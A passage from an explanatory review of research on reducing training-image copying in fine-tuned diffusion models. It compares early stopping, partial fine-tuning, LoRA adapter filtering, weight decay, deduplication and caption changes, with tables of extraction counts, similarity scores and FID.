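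They also fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with four kinds of caption. Copying was lowest when every image had the caption "An image", higher with unique captions made of random words, and highest when a captioning model described each image individually. The exact solution is no different for the two kinds of unique caption, so the difference in copying between them must come from training. A network that already associates words with pictures probably links a fitting description to its image faster than a random one. Training the text encoder as well increased copying further, especially with unique captions.

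The individual descriptions also gave the best FID, 17.7 against 40 to 47 for the other captions, so the model that copied most again had the best score.

Pretraining also has an advantage. The network can already produce good images, which should shorten the generalisation time τ_gen and could leave a safe window even for very small datasets. Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026), in *From Gist to Verbatim*, show this for a single image. They froze Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained only a few vectors that take the place of a caption. Within about 100 steps, the samples showed the right kind of subject in varying poses and settings. By about step 2,500, every starting noise produced the training image.

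Across 30 target images, similarity in content reached half its final improvement about 21 times sooner than similarity in exact appearance. Stopping between these two stages gives new pictures of the same subject, and the vectors from this point also worked better for editing. However, Stable Diffusion itself had generated most of the targets. Content also improved before exact appearance with outside photographs, but the intermediate stage could weaken or vanish for images very unlike the pretraining data. This could make early stopping less useful for specialised images such as medical scans.

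### Training a small part of the network

A developer can also limit capacity by freezing most of the pretrained network. Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity Control is an Effective Memorization Mitigation Mechanism in Text-Conditional Diffusion Models*, tested this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 110,000 chest X-rays and their radiology reports. They compared full fine-tuning of the U-Net with three restricted methods. The first trains only the attention layers, the second (SV-DIFF) adjusts only the singular values of the weight matrices, and the third (DiffFit) trains mainly biases and added scaling factors.

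In *MemControl*, Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) searched automatically for the best parts of the U-Net to train. They tried many combinations on 1 per cent of the data plus 100 images repeated 50 times each, and scored each combination on copying and FID. The best combination trained 0.019 per cent of the U-Net's parameters.

Both papers count copies with the extraction test of Nasr and colleagues, which identifies prompts that repeatedly produce nearly identical images. They also report the average cosine distance from each sample to its nearest training image.

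| What was trained | Images extracted | Distance to nearest training image | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.801 | 323.8 |
| Whole U-Net | 356 | 0.029 | 35.8 |
| Attention layers | 358 | 0.031 | 40.3 |
| DiffFit | 69 | 0.061 | 15.2 |
| SV-DIFF | 63 | 0.062 | 12.8 |
| MemControl | 28 | 0.114 | 11.9 |

The most restricted methods both reduced copying and improved FID. One likely reason is that the fully fine-tuned model produced nearly the same X-ray for every starting noise, and this lack of variety worsens FID. Training only the attention layers didn't help, so freezing part of the network isn't enough by itself.

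The extraction counts need some caution. When Dutt and colleagues repeated the comparison on Imagenette, the test counted 105 images as extracted from the model before any fine-tuning, 108 after MemControl and 226 after full fine-tuning. Some of the 105 may come from pretraining, and others may be false positives. The test could also count images as copied when they only show the lack of variety that Kim and Lee describe.

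The results also don't show that capacity is the cause. Like small networks, the restricted models might only be slower to copy training images. Their capacity isn't negligible either. MemControl trained about 160,000 of the U-Net's roughly 860 million parameters, enough to store about ten 512 × 512 pictures in Stable Diffusion's compressed form at one parameter per stored number. An image takes less new storage than this in a pretrained network, which already contains most of what is needed to draw it. Saglietti and colleagues reproduced an image with eight vectors, or 8,192 numbers, about half the size of such a compressed picture.

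### Adapters and weight decay

The most common restricted fine-tuning method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each pretrained weight matrix W unchanged and adds a product BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows, and r is the rank. For a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix, which has 1.6 million weights, a rank-4 adapter has 10,240 weights. People share the small adapter files without the training images.

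Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, cite a finding from *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* that copying increases with LoRA rank. Yet *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that practitioners often choose the rank informally or borrow it from work on language models. It tests how ranks from 2 to 32 affect image quality on CIFAR-10.

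Yu and colleagues reduce copying in an adapter after it has been trained. They split its weight update BA into directions and measure how well each one aligns with the main directions of the pretrained matrix. Their filter deletes those that align no better than random directions would. Keeping only the well-aligned directions reduced copying to the level of the original model, while keeping only the others left copying high and lowered quality. The filter's effect resembles that of early stopping.

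They also applied the filter to 20 public adapters for characters, celebrities and styles. Ten raters judged that it suppressed the copyrighted character better than four other methods in every case. But a user may want the adapter for that character, so this test doesn't distinguish novelty from a loss of fidelity.

There is less evidence on weight decay. On an adapter, it pulls BA towards zero and so returns the model towards the pretrained one. In full fine-tuning, it pulls all the weights towards zero, which could also erase useful knowledge. Somepalli and colleagues still found copying with a weight decay of 0.01, but this was a weak test of its effect, because at their learning rate the usual form of weight decay would shrink the weights by only about 0.5 per cent over the whole run. Saglietti and colleagues found that their trained vectors grew longer as the samples approached the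 target, which suggests that a stronger penalty on length could delay copying.

### Removing duplicates and changing captions

Somepalli and colleagues tested duplicates and captions together. In the runs with duplicates, training sampled the duplicated images five times as often as the others. The table gives their similarity score, where lower is better.

| Training set | Original captions | 20 extra captions per image |
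|---|---|---|
| Duplicated images, same caption each time | 0.663 | 0.470 |
| Duplicated images, different captions | 0.576 | 0.470 |
| No duplicates | 0.638 | 0.420 |

Removing the duplicates lowered the score by 0.025, while varying the captions lowered it by 0.193. A dataset with duplicates and several captions per image led to less copying than one with no duplicates and a single caption per image.

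Extra captions don't change the exact solution if each one still belongs to a single image. They probably work by slowing memorisation. With 21 captions per image, the network trains on each caption only about eight times in 160 passes through the data, so with longer training it could start copying training images again.

General captions change the exact solution because several images can then share the same caption. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models*, used a language model to shorten the captions of 10,000 web images to about five words. In nearly the same set-up, the similarity score fell from 0.662 to 0.449 with no change in FID. Mixing a little of an unrelated image and half of its caption into each training example lowered the score further, to 0.374, and slightly improved the FID. An equal mix of the two images lowered the score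 to 0.257 but badly degraded image quality, with an FID of 62.

On the chest X-rays, Dutt and colleagues compared limited capacity with one caption change, adding random words during training. With full fine-tuning, this reduced the extracted images only from 356 to 320 and raised the FID to 67.5, so SV-DIFF did far better. But random words are a weak baseline. In experiments by Somepalli and colleagues, adding them during training made no difference when the data had no duplicates, and they helped only when added to the prompt at generation. Dutt and colleagues did not test the stronger method of using several full captions per image. They also rule out removing duplicates from medical images because the images all look similar.

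Yu and colleagues compared duplicate removal with two ways of restricting an adapter: their filter and differentially private training, which caps each example's gradient and adds noise to it. To provoke copying, they repeated 50 images 50 times each. The table gives the SSCD similarity between the samples and these repeated images for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | Pokémon | Celebrity faces | Art |
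|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Differentially private training | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Filtered adapter | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Removing duplicates worked about as well as private training, which scored lower on visual quality on all three datasets. The filter had the lowest similarity on each dataset, but the experiment favours methods that target heavy repetition. The Pokémon set has only about 800 images, so the 2,500 repeated entries would make up about three quarters of the training data.
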